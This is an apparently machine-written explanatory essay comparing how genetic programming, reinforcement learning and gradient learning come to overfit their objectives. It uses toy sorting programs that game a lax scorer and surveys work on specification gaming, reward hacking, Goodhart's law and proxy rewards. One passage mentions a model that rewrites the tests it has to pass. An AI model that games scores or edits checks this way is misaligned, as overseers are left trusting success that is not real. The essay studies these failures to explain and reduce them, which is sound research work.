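# Whether Overfitting to an Objective Is the Same Problem in Genetic Programming, Reinforcement Learning and Other Gradient-Based Learning

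## The learning methods and three ways a score can mislead

Overfitting to an objective is the tendency of a learning method to raise its score, or objective, without achieving what its designers wanted, the intended goal. Researchers who evolve programs call the score fitness, and those in reinforcement learning call it reward. In supervised learning it is usually a loss, which training lowers instead. A score rarely captures all of the intended goal. The goal is often hard to measure at all, so designers use a proxy, such as distance covered in a simulator for a robot that should walk well. Economists describe what tends to follow with Goodhart's law, which Lehman (2019) quotes in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

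*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolving programs and simulated creatures, many of them about misleading scores. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from other parts of machine learning and argues that such surprises are not specific to evolution. Together, the collections are strong evidence that these failures are widespread, but weaker evidence that they are one problem, because the editors picked striking stories (the 2018 collection drew on 90 submissions) and each story has its own task, scorer and learner. In 2019, Lehman asked whether evolutionary methods raise different kinds of safety concern from the rest of machine learning, and left the question open.

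### One loop, six methods

Suppose a designer wants a program that puts any list of numbers into ascending order. The designer has ten training lists and a scorer (the code, model or person that computes the objective) that awards a point for each output in which no number comes before a smaller one. Every method below runs the same loop on this task. It proposes candidates, runs them on the ten lists, collects their scores, uses the scores to change what it proposes next, and repeats. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, depict evolutionary computation as a similar cycle, which also fits gradient-based learning with little change. The methods differ in what counts as a candidate and in what the score changes.

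In genetic programming, the candidates are whole programs. The standard form stores each one as a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points and variables at the tips. The system starts with random trees, scores them, picks parents from among the high scorers, and makes children by swapping branches between two parents (crossover) or by replacing a branch with a randomly grown one (mutation). The population changes from one generation to the next. In *Experiments in Program Synthesis with Grammatical Evolution*, O'Neill, Nicolau and Agapitos (2014) tried genetic programming on sorting, with five training lists and, in most set-ups, 500 programs over 100 generations. They never got a working sort from loops, comparisons and assignments alone. Once they added a ready-made instruction for swapping two entries, all 100 runs with nested loops succeeded.

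Evolution strategies work on a model of fixed shape, typically a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Each candidate is a copy of the model with random noise added to every parameter. Each copy sorts the ten lists, and the method then moves the model's parameters in the direction of the noise that produced high scores. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models with billions of parameters, using 30 noisy copies a round. Earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

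Supervised gradient learning adjusts a single model and never tries out alternatives. Every training list comes with its right answer, the loss measures how far the model's output is from that answer, and calculus gives the direction to nudge each parameter to reduce the loss. An empty output earns nothing because the scorer has the right answers, but supervised learning is still not immune to bad scorers. Lehman points out that accuracy on labelled data is nearly always a proxy itself. For example, a model may accurately predict who will repay a loan by using traits, such as race, that a lender may not lawfully use.

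Policy gradient methods are the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each list, the model produces several outputs, piece by piece and partly at random, and the update makes the pieces of the better-rewarded outputs more likely. Each candidate is an output, whereas in evolution strategies it is an altered model. The method needs a score but not an example of a right answer, and in mathematics and code the score now often comes from a program that checks the work. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a checker can accept a response that fails the task.

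Best-of-n is the simplest case. A fixed model writes n sorting programs, the scorer runs them all, and the designer keeps the one with the highest score. The model is never updated, so if the winner is a bad program, selection by score must have let it through.

The newest arrangement keeps the population of genetic programming but uses a language model to make the mutations. The model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a changed version. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve this way. FunSearch keeps a database of programs in separate groups, or islands, and copies high scorers into the model's prompt. The score therefore changes the database, and so what the model reads next, but not the model's parameters. According to *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), the feedback is usually little more than a program and its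 overall score. *EvoMaestro* (2026) says the approach requires a solution that is an executable program and a metric that is computable and "sufficiently reliable".

### Three bad programs with perfect scores

Suppose all ten training lists happen to be in descending order and nobody notices. At least three bad programs would then score ten out of ten.

One of them has memorised the training lists. It stores a table of ten answers and returns any other list unchanged. Testing it on a few new lists would reveal this, even if they were descending like the training lists and marked by the same scorer.

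Another program returns an empty list whatever the input. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the scorer awards the point. Lehman and colleagues recount that when MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a repair system based on genetic programming, on a faulty sorting program, GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, and the tests passed. No input list can expose such a program with this scorer, so somebody has to look at the output or change the scorer. A scorer that checks each place in the output against the number that belongs there would catch the fault, and *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) used a scorer of that sort.

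The last program reverses its input. Reversing a descending list sorts it, so the program's output is correct on all ten lists and on any new descending list. A stricter scorer would find no error in these outputs. Only a list of another kind can reveal the error, such as 4, 9, 2, which the program returns as 2, 9, 4.

Regularities like this are easy to introduce by accident. Each of the five training lists in the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues contains every whole number from zero up to one less than its length, once each. A program that placed each number at the position equal to its value would sort all five lists but fail on a list such as 3, 40, 7. Their grammar prevented this shortcut because it gave programs no way to use a number from the list as a position. If the grammar had allowed it, the shortcut would have scored the same as a real sort.

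### Splitting the shortfall

The three programs mark out three places where a score and success in use can part company. Put everything on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the score on the training cases and $S$ the expected score on fresh cases of the same kind. Let $G$ be the true rate of success at the intended goal on that same kind of case, and $U$ the true rate of success on the cases that the program meets in use. Then

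$$S_{\text{train}} - U = (S_{\text{train}} - S) + (S - G) + (G - U).$$

The first bracket is the sampling gap, the second is the specification gap, and the third is the deployment gap. The equation holds by arithmetic alone, since $S$ and $G$ cancel, but it is useful for finding which gap a loss comes from.

In this example, a fifth of the lists in use are in descending order and the rest are shuffled. A fourth program has a mix of faults. Of its ten training lists, seven are ordinary, two contain negative numbers and one is very long. The program reverses ordinary lists, returns an empty list for lists with negative numbers, and has stored the answer to the one long training list but returns other long lists unchanged. Fresh descending lists come in the same proportions, so it scores 0.9 on them, including 0.2 for empty lists, but correctly sorts only 0.7. In use, it correctly sorts 0.7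 of the descending fifth, which is 0.14 of all lists.

| Program | $S_{\text{train}}$ | $S$ | $G$ | $U$ | Sampling gap | Specification gap | Deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the ten lists | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns an empty list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses its input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mixture | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

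The mixed program falls short by 0.86 in total. A careful tester who runs the original scorer on some held-out descending lists sees the score drop from 1 to 0.9, but misses the other 0.76.

A gap can be negative, for example when a scorer rejects correct answers over their formatting, and a negative gap can offset a positive one in the total. The order of measurement can also determine which gap a loss is counted under. A program might store the ten training answers and return an empty list for everything else. Its score stays at 1 on fresh lists, so the sum counts the entire loss as a specification gap, even though the program has memorised the ten training lists and sorts no others correctly. Measuring true success on the training lists first, and then on fresh lists, would count the same loss as a sampling gap.

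Whether the reversing program's loss counts as a deployment loss or a sampling loss depends on what "the same kind" means. It is sensible to define the kind by the process that produced the lists, and that process produced descending ones. The order can hardly be bad luck, since a random arrangement of ten different numbers has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of being descending. If the kind were simply "lists of numbers", the program would fail on fresh cases of the same kind, and its loss would count as a sampling loss. With real data, nobody knows the process so exactly, and telling an unlucky sample from a different population is often a judgement call.

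### What different authors call these failures

In its textbook sense, "overfitting" is a problem of the sampling gap. The textbook section *Overfitting* traces it to a model picking up chance correlations in the training data that don't hold in the wider domain. *What is overfitting?* (2021), a philosophical abstract, separates two ideas within this sense, a large difference between training and test error and the claim that a simpler model would have generalised better. It attributes some apparent puzzles to confusing the two. A large network that fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to generalise better. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also considers overfitting by people, in which competitors check their progress against one held-out set so often that they adapt to it. It found little evidence that this did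 much damage across more than a hundred Kaggle contests.

In automated program repair, where software fixes bugs and a suite of tests scores the fixes, "overfitting" has a wider meaning. Smith, Barr and colleagues applied the word to patches in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* because tests are an imperfect measure of correctness. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) credits them with the term "overfitting patch" and defines it as an incorrect patch that passes every available test because the tests are weak. Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, define it as a patch that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. GenProg's empty list meets the first definition, but it meets the second only if the hidden tests are stricter than the visible ones, since it would also pass hidden tests that were equally lax.

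Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, define specification overfitting for systems with a main task metric and an extra metric for a property such as fairness or robustness. It occurs when work on the extra metric improves it but worsens the main metric or another extra one. If speed were the extra metric, a sorting program that got faster by sorting less accurately would be an example. The empty list would not be, because it exploits a fault in the main objective, which Roth and colleagues class as misalignment. Their survey suggests that researchers don't consistently check for these side effects. Of 74 papers that measured an extra property, 62 also tried to improve it, and 48 studied how the attempt affected other metrics.

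The term "specification gaming" comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues' *Specification gaming* (2020), which defines it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The empty list fits this definition exactly. The paper also counts the choice of training environment as part of the specification. By that standard, the ten descending lists are a specification error too, so the reversing program is also a case of specification gaming. Other researchers use a separate term for the reversing program's failure, goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations after training on an objective that was correct for the training cases.

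"Reward hacking" has the most meanings. For Lehman it is any case where optimisation maximises the score in an unexpected way without achieving the objective. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) requires the trained reward to rise while performance on the true objective falls. A learner that sorted six lists in ten and then switched to returning empty lists has hacked its reward in both senses. If it had found the empty list in its first hour and never sorted anything, it would have hacked its reward only in Lehman's sense, because its true performance could not have fallen. The formal literature, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reviews, also has a definition that involves no learner. A proxy is hackable if it scores some policy, or way of acting, strictly higher than another that is strictly better by the true reward. The lax sorting scorer is hackable in this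 sense before any training, because it ranks the empty list above a program that actually sorts nine lists in ten.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* also distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task set in a prompt. A chatbot that learns to flatter because its reward model scores flattery highly is only exploiting a faulty reward. A model that rewrites the tests it has to pass is task gaming, and it may have learned to do this from a faulty reward or from another source, such as documents about cheating. In its plain sense, reward hacking means scoring well through a flaw in the objective or scorer without achieving the intended goal. That covers the empty list but not memorising or reversing.

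### When two failures are the same problem

To judge whether two failures are the same problem, asking whether the same feature of the set-up causes both, whether the same check detects both, and whether the same change removes both is more useful than settling the vocabulary, which would not answer the question.

The test of cause is the hardest to apply, because the answer depends on how specifically the cause is described. In general terms, all three sorting programs arose because the method relied on the score, and each program scored as high as a real sort. In specific terms, one program memorised the answers because there were only ten lists, another returned an empty list because "in order" was carelessly defined, and the third reversed its input because of how somebody picked the lists. A designer can act on the specific causes, which is a reason to prefer them.

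Fresh lists catch one of the three programs, a better scorer catches another, and lists of another kind catch the third. Even when failures share a name, one method may not detect them all. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested several tools for spotting overfitting patches under realistic conditions. Simple random selection outperformed the tools in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the tool.

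The cases differ most in their remedies. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the engineer Kenneth Kinnear found in the early 1990s that rewarding shorter sorting programs also made them work better on unseen data. This is a sound remedy for memorising, because storing a table of answers makes a program longer. It backfires when programs can score well by returning an empty list, because hardly any program is shorter than that. It probably also favours programs that reverse the list, since reversing needs less code than a general sort.

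The same tests apply between methods, and there the early evidence is mixed. Fixing the lax scorer stops the empty list from scoring well in genetic programming, evolution strategies, policy gradient and best-of-n alike, which looks like one problem with one remedy. Krakovna and colleagues take roughly this view. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, although they add that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate flaw that a weaker one misses. Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies hacked a reward less than reinforcement learning did. If that result holds up, the scorer can't be the whole cause. Some remedies also don't transfer to other methods. A common one in reinforcement learning penalises KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. Genetic programming that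 begins with random trees has no trained model to stay close to.

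## Why picking the highest score also picks errors

Genetic programming, reinforcement learning and other gradient-based methods all favour candidates that score higher, whether those candidates are programs, noisy copies of a network or single outputs. The score never exactly matches what the designers want, so a candidate may score well because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. A method that uses only the score cannot distinguish the two, so it favours overrated candidates along with good ones. If this explains the failures, they share a single underlying problem, and the choice of learning method matters little.

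### The winner is usually overrated

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online article on AI alignment, starts with auctions to explain the idea. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids an unbiased but imprecise estimate of its value. The winner has probably bid too much, because the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. The optimizer's curse is the same effect when choosing the option with the highest estimated value in any setting.

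A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let each candidate's score be $s = v + e$, its value plus an error. Suppose that value and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so that 0 is the value of an average candidate. Since the two have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to account for a high total, and each makes up half of it on average:

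$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

If the variances of value and error differ, value makes up $\sigma_v^2/(\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2)$ of a high score. When the error variance is nine times the value variance, that share is one tenth.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so best-of-n with 100 candidates picks one that scores about 3.5 on average and has a value of about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.4 and has a value of about 2.7. The overestimate grows from 1.8 to 2.7, but the value grows just as much, so a widening gap between score and value is not by itself evidence of harm. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with observing that, in this normal case, picking the highest score is still the best strategy.

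The error in the model can come from any source. Suppose half of its variance comes from lucky test cases and half from a fault in the scorer. On fresh cases, the best of 100 would score about 2.7 instead of 3.5, while its value would still be 1.8. The same selection produces a sampling gap and a specification gap of equal size, which is good evidence for a common cause, but fresh cases reveal only the sampling gap.

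How well the model fits depends on the method. It fits best-of-n closely, because best-of-n draws separate candidates and keeps the top one. In genetic programming, later candidates descend from earlier winners and inherit both their errors and their merits. Supervised gradient learning has no list of candidates, although Arbital argues that following the slope of a faulty score is still an implicit search that amplifies upward errors. The effect probably has the same direction in all these methods, but the model's numbers don't carry over.

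### When a higher score means a worse result

Selection can do harm only if the simple model changes, for example if some candidates have much larger errors than others. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that are typically off by $2. Another five are each worth minus $20, with estimates that are typically off by $100. A random pick is worth minus $5 on average. Picking the highest estimate leads to a bad action about nine times in ten, for an average of about minus $17. The errors are all normally distributed and unbiased, but the worst actions have the least reliable estimates. Somebody who knew how reliable each estimate was could discount the unreliable ones, but a method that uses only the scores cannot.

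A flaw may also affect only a few candidates. In the same normal model, for example, one candidate in 1,000 might exploit a flaw that adds 100 points to its score, although its real value is only average.

| Candidates | Winner's score, no flaw | Winner's value, no flaw | Winner's value, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
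| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 100 candidates, usually none exploits the flaw in the score, and the highest scorer is still better than a random candidate. With 10,000, at least one almost certainly exploits it, and picking the highest scorer works no better than picking at random. A designer who tested the set-up on a small scale would have seen value rise with score.

Heavy-tailed errors have a similar effect without any single flaw. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than on any exponential curve, as with financial returns. When value and error are both normal, a total of 20 most likely consists of two tens, because two fairly extreme numbers are far more likely than one very extreme number. When the error is heavy-tailed, the total more likely comes from one enormous error, and the value can be anything. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and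 Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value of candidates above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the value and has a light enough tail, and value has no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. They find the strong form when value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, value first rises and then falls back to the average. Their rule of thumb for such cases is that even with a correlation of 0.99 between score and value, it is unwise to select more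 strictly than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But when value has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme value, and the score becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, doesn't rule out the problem. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one output in a million. Training that raises this to one in 100 adds about 20 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Raising the frequency of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, at a divergence of about 0.00015. The same gain takes less divergence when the errors are larger, so a model can earn a very high average score while staying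 close to its starting point and becoming no more useful.

The limited evidence available suggests that real errors are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for texts with unusually high scores found none extreme enough to matter. A model that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of over 13.

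The theorem implies that optimisation should be safe when errors are light-tailed and independent of value, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured falling quality in language models trained hard on learned rewards. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, which seems the most likely explanation. In their example, value is normally distributed, candidates with values between −1 and 1 have errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. Nearly all the top scorers then come from the middle group and have large errors. The paper gives their expected value as 0 in the limit, but it works out at 1, because their values concentrate near the top of that group's range. With either figure, selecting for higher scores eventually stops increasing value, even though the errors are light-tailed.

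A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how damaging a dependent error can be. They drew 100,000 settings for a toy recommendation system and ranked them with a measure that underestimated how strongly users get hooked on what they have already seen. Across the settings, the measure correlated at 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The best setting gave a satisfaction of 56,539, but the setting with the highest measured score gave 986.

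### How lucky a candidate can get on a finite test

When errors come only from having a limited number of test cases, probability theory gives an upper bound on them. If 1,000 candidates answer ten yes-or-no cases by guessing, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, so there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right.

More generally, take a candidate chosen before anyone sees the $n$ test cases. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score exceeds its true success rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $k$ candidates, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most $k$ times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting that chance to $\delta$ and solving gives

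$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 cases and $\delta$ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that no candidate is overrated by more than 0.07. Raising the number of candidates to a million increases this limit only to 0.09, because it depends on $k$ only through its logarithm. With 1,000 candidates but only ten cases, the limit is 0.70, which is hardly any protection. Testing on too few cases therefore weakens the guarantee much more than searching through more candidates does.

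However, the formula requires the candidates to be fixed in advance. Genetic programming breeds new programs from those that did well on the same cases, so $k$ has to count every program the search could have produced, not only those it ran. There are $2^{1000}$ possible programs of 1,000 bits, so the ceiling on luck is 0.59 with 1,000 cases and 0.06 with 100,000. There are fewer short programs, which is one reason to expect them to generalise better.

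The bound also covers only the sampling gap, so it does not protect against the program that returns an empty list. The same selection equation describes both lucky guesses and scorer faults, but adding test cases removes only the lucky guesses.

### One law or several

El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. In supervised learning, the goal is accuracy on all data of a certain kind, while the measure is accuracy on a training sample. They treat accuracy on the sample as a proxy for the goal, just as a citation count is a proxy for good research. The comparison holds for selection, but it doesn't yet yield predictions, and they concede that it is unclear which probability distribution best describes the parameters of a heavily trained model.

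In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) go much further, proposing one mechanism, "proxy failure", for neuroscience, economics and ecology as well. They argue that wherever people or processes reward or select by an imperfect proxy, the proxy comes under pressure and tends to track the goal less well, though the failure is often only partial. This qualification matters because the normal model has such a pressure and yet value keeps rising. The mechanism is general enough to explain why scores and goals drift apart in any field, but not when the drift becomes harmful.

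The philosopher Sven Neth asks in *Against Proxy Optimization* when maximising a proxy makes things worse. In one of his examples, two goods, $x$ and $y$, share a budget of $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. True value is $x + y$, but the proxy counts only $x$. The best feasible choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64, whereas maximising the proxy gives about 4.25 of $x$ and none of $y$. Someone who started with 3 of each drops from 6 to 4.25, but someone who started with 2 of each gains slightly. Neth's condition for harm is that the neglected good starts above its minimum and that any outcome with that good at its minimum is worse than the starting point, which is plausible but not always true.

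In Neth's example, the proxy measures $x$ perfectly, but value falls because effort spent on the measured good is no longer available for the unmeasured one. This mechanism differs from the optimizer's curse because it doesn't involve picking a lucky error, so a larger sample of test cases would not reduce the loss.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

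- **Regressional:** selecting on a noisy measure also selects the noise. This is the calculation for the best of 100, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it.
- **Extremal:** selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read accurately in ordinary weather but too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits.
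- **Causal:** acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal. A model of wind speed helps to site a windmill, but many windmills in one place slow the wind.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. In the story of the cobra bounty in colonial India, people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Learned rewards can fail in several of these ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Training then lengthens the answers without improving them, which is a causal failure. Adversarial failures were not expected in the paper's experiments, because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies.

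The differences affect what a designer should do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional error the easiest to beat, since a designer who knows how noisy the score is can correct for it with Bayesian reasoning. It compares going from regressional to extremal error with going from interpolation to extrapolation, where the known noise level is no longer a guide. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether regressional error belongs under Goodhart's law, because the law suggests something going unexpectedly wrong, while regressional error is an unavoidable result of using an imperfect measure. If that is right, regressional error is the most benign of the mechanisms, as well as the only one certain to affect every method.

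### What is provable about proxy rewards

A proxy would be safe however a learner searches if it never ranked a worse policy above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

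The example assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also clean the attic nine times in ten, the proxy that counts two rooms fails too, because it gives a worse policy the higher score. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and earns a true reward of 1, while always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and earns a true reward of 1.9.

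Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equal. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in a space of policies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in policy raises the expected reward under one function and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy doesn't help, because such changes are still possible among them.

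For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. This suggests a difference between methods, because genetic programming with a size limit chooses from a finite list of programs, whereas a policy gradient can adjust probabilities by tiny amounts. But the difference is slight in practice, since the existence of an unhackable proxy doesn't help a designer find it.

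The theorem assumes nothing about the search, so it applies to any learner that can reach the policies in question, but it can't be used to predict whether a particular learner will reach the bad ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their definition counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable because some policy ignores the dishes and solves climate change, though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

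Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward ends up lowering the true reward in small artificial worlds, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one in varying proportions, then optimised it with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, true reward rose at first and then fell. They explain the fall with the same geometry. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may now lower the true reward.

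As with Neth's budget, a limit on what is possible forces a trade-off, and optimizing the proxy leads to the wrong one. Here the trade-off has many dimensions. The method computed good policies from a full description of each world rather than from samples, so lucky draws can't explain the falls in true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop, given an upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. It lost this much because guarding against the worst proxy means stopping early for all of them, even though most would have done no harm.

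### Where counting candidates stops working

The argument from selection depends only on how many candidates could have won and how large their errors could be, so it leaves out how a method gets from one candidate to the next. For large neural networks, this omits too much. For example, a network with 10 million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, might learn from a million labelled images. If every possible network counts as a candidate, the union bound limits the error due to luck to about 7.4, even though the largest possible error is 1. Yet networks of this size often classify new images well.

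More refined counts have similar problems. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes training several standard networks on images with random labels. The networks fitted these labels easily, but their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The models and training procedure were the same as with real labels. Any bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends only on the range of functions a network can represent must therefore be loose enough to cover the random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap is small with real ones. The paper rules out several classical explanations of generalization on these grounds.

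*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) proves a related failure for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. Uniform convergence bounds, like the union bound, cover a whole set of models at once. The paper constructs a task on which the classifier labels most new data correctly after a single gradient step, but these bounds fail to show that it will. In the classical theory, uniform convergence is necessary for a problem to be learnable in general. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the result doesn't contradict this, because uniform convergence may still fail to explain one particular algorithm on one particular kind of data.

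Part of the explanation must then be which networks a training method reaches on real data. Two methods could search the same set of networks using the same imperfect score and still end up with networks that make different errors.

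## Fitting the test cases instead of the task

Evolved programs and trained networks can both fit their training cases without learning the task. In practice, size is a poor guide to the sampling gap for either method, although there are reasons to expect it to matter. A longer program or a larger network can store more answers, and the union bound, which limits how far luck can inflate a score, loosens as the number of possible candidates grows.

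### Bloat and overfitting in evolved programs

After some generations, the average size of evolved programs tends to rise quickly without a matching gain in score, which researchers call bloat. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) lists five theories of its cause. One is that inactive code, such as a branch that adds $y - y$ to a formula, protects a program during crossover. Crossover often ruins a good program by replacing a part that matters, so a program padded with inactive code is more likely to pass on its working parts intact. Another theory is that any function can be written as many more long programs than short ones, so a search that has stopped improving drifts towards the long ones.

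Silva (2011), in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, favours a third explanation. Swapping branches between two parents doesn't change their average size, but repeated swapping produces many tiny programs. Selection removes these because they score badly, which raises the average size of the rest.

None of these mechanisms requires the extra code to fit noise. Adding $y - y$ to a program changes none of its predictions, so it can't widen the sampling gap. Many researchers still expected bloat and overfitting to occur together, because of the principle that the best model is the one that takes the least information to write down.

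Vanneschi and Silva (2009) tested that expectation in *Using Operator Equalisation for Prediction of Drug Toxicity with Genetic Programming*. They suspected that bloat was causing overfitting in programs that predict how toxic a drug is, so they removed the bloat with operator equalisation, which sorts programs into bins by length and gives more places to lengths whose programs have scored well. A full bin accepts a new program only if that program beats everything already there. The bloat disappeared but the overfitting did not, and they concluded that the two are independent.

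*Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting* (2009) describes a similar experiment on predicting how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream. Programs evolved without bloat were smaller than those from standard genetic programming and generalised no worse. Overfitting is easy on this task because there are fewer training molecules than measurements a program can use. According to Silva, the dataset has 260 molecules with 241 measurements each, and every run trains on a random 70% of the molecules, or 182.

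To study the relationship more closely, Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, proposed a separate measure for each of the three quantities. They tried the measures on a simple function of two variables and two real regression problems, and called the results encouraging. This tested the measures more than the relationship between the quantities. Dabhi and Chaudhary describe a bloat measure that compares growth in average length with improvement in average fitness since the first generation. They also describe an overfitting measure that counts a program only if it does worse on test data than both its own training result and the test result of the best program so far. The weakness of the overfitting measure is that its result depends on how the data is split.

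Functional complexity concerns how a program's output behaves, not how long its code is. The formula $\sin(1000x)$ is short, but its output swings up and down about 159 times as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. A page of algebra that simplifies to $2x$ gives a straight line. The short formula can pass through scattered points by accident much more easily.

*Soft target and functional complexity reduction* supports this distinction. It found no correlation between a program's size and how well it generalised. Penalising complex behaviour alone often reduced overfitting but never eliminated it. Adding a second technique, which feeds a model's earlier outputs back into the fitness score, eliminated it on every problem in the study. The evidence that size matters little is fairly consistent, but Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva contributed to much of it, and it comes mostly from regression on modest datasets.

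A recent theoretical result seems to point the other way. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, prove a limit on the sampling gap for evolved formulas. With losses between 0 and 1, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, every formula within the size and depth limits satisfies

$$L \le \hat{L} + C_1 RG\sqrt{\frac{s}{m}} + C_2 B\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{T}|}{m}} + C_3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

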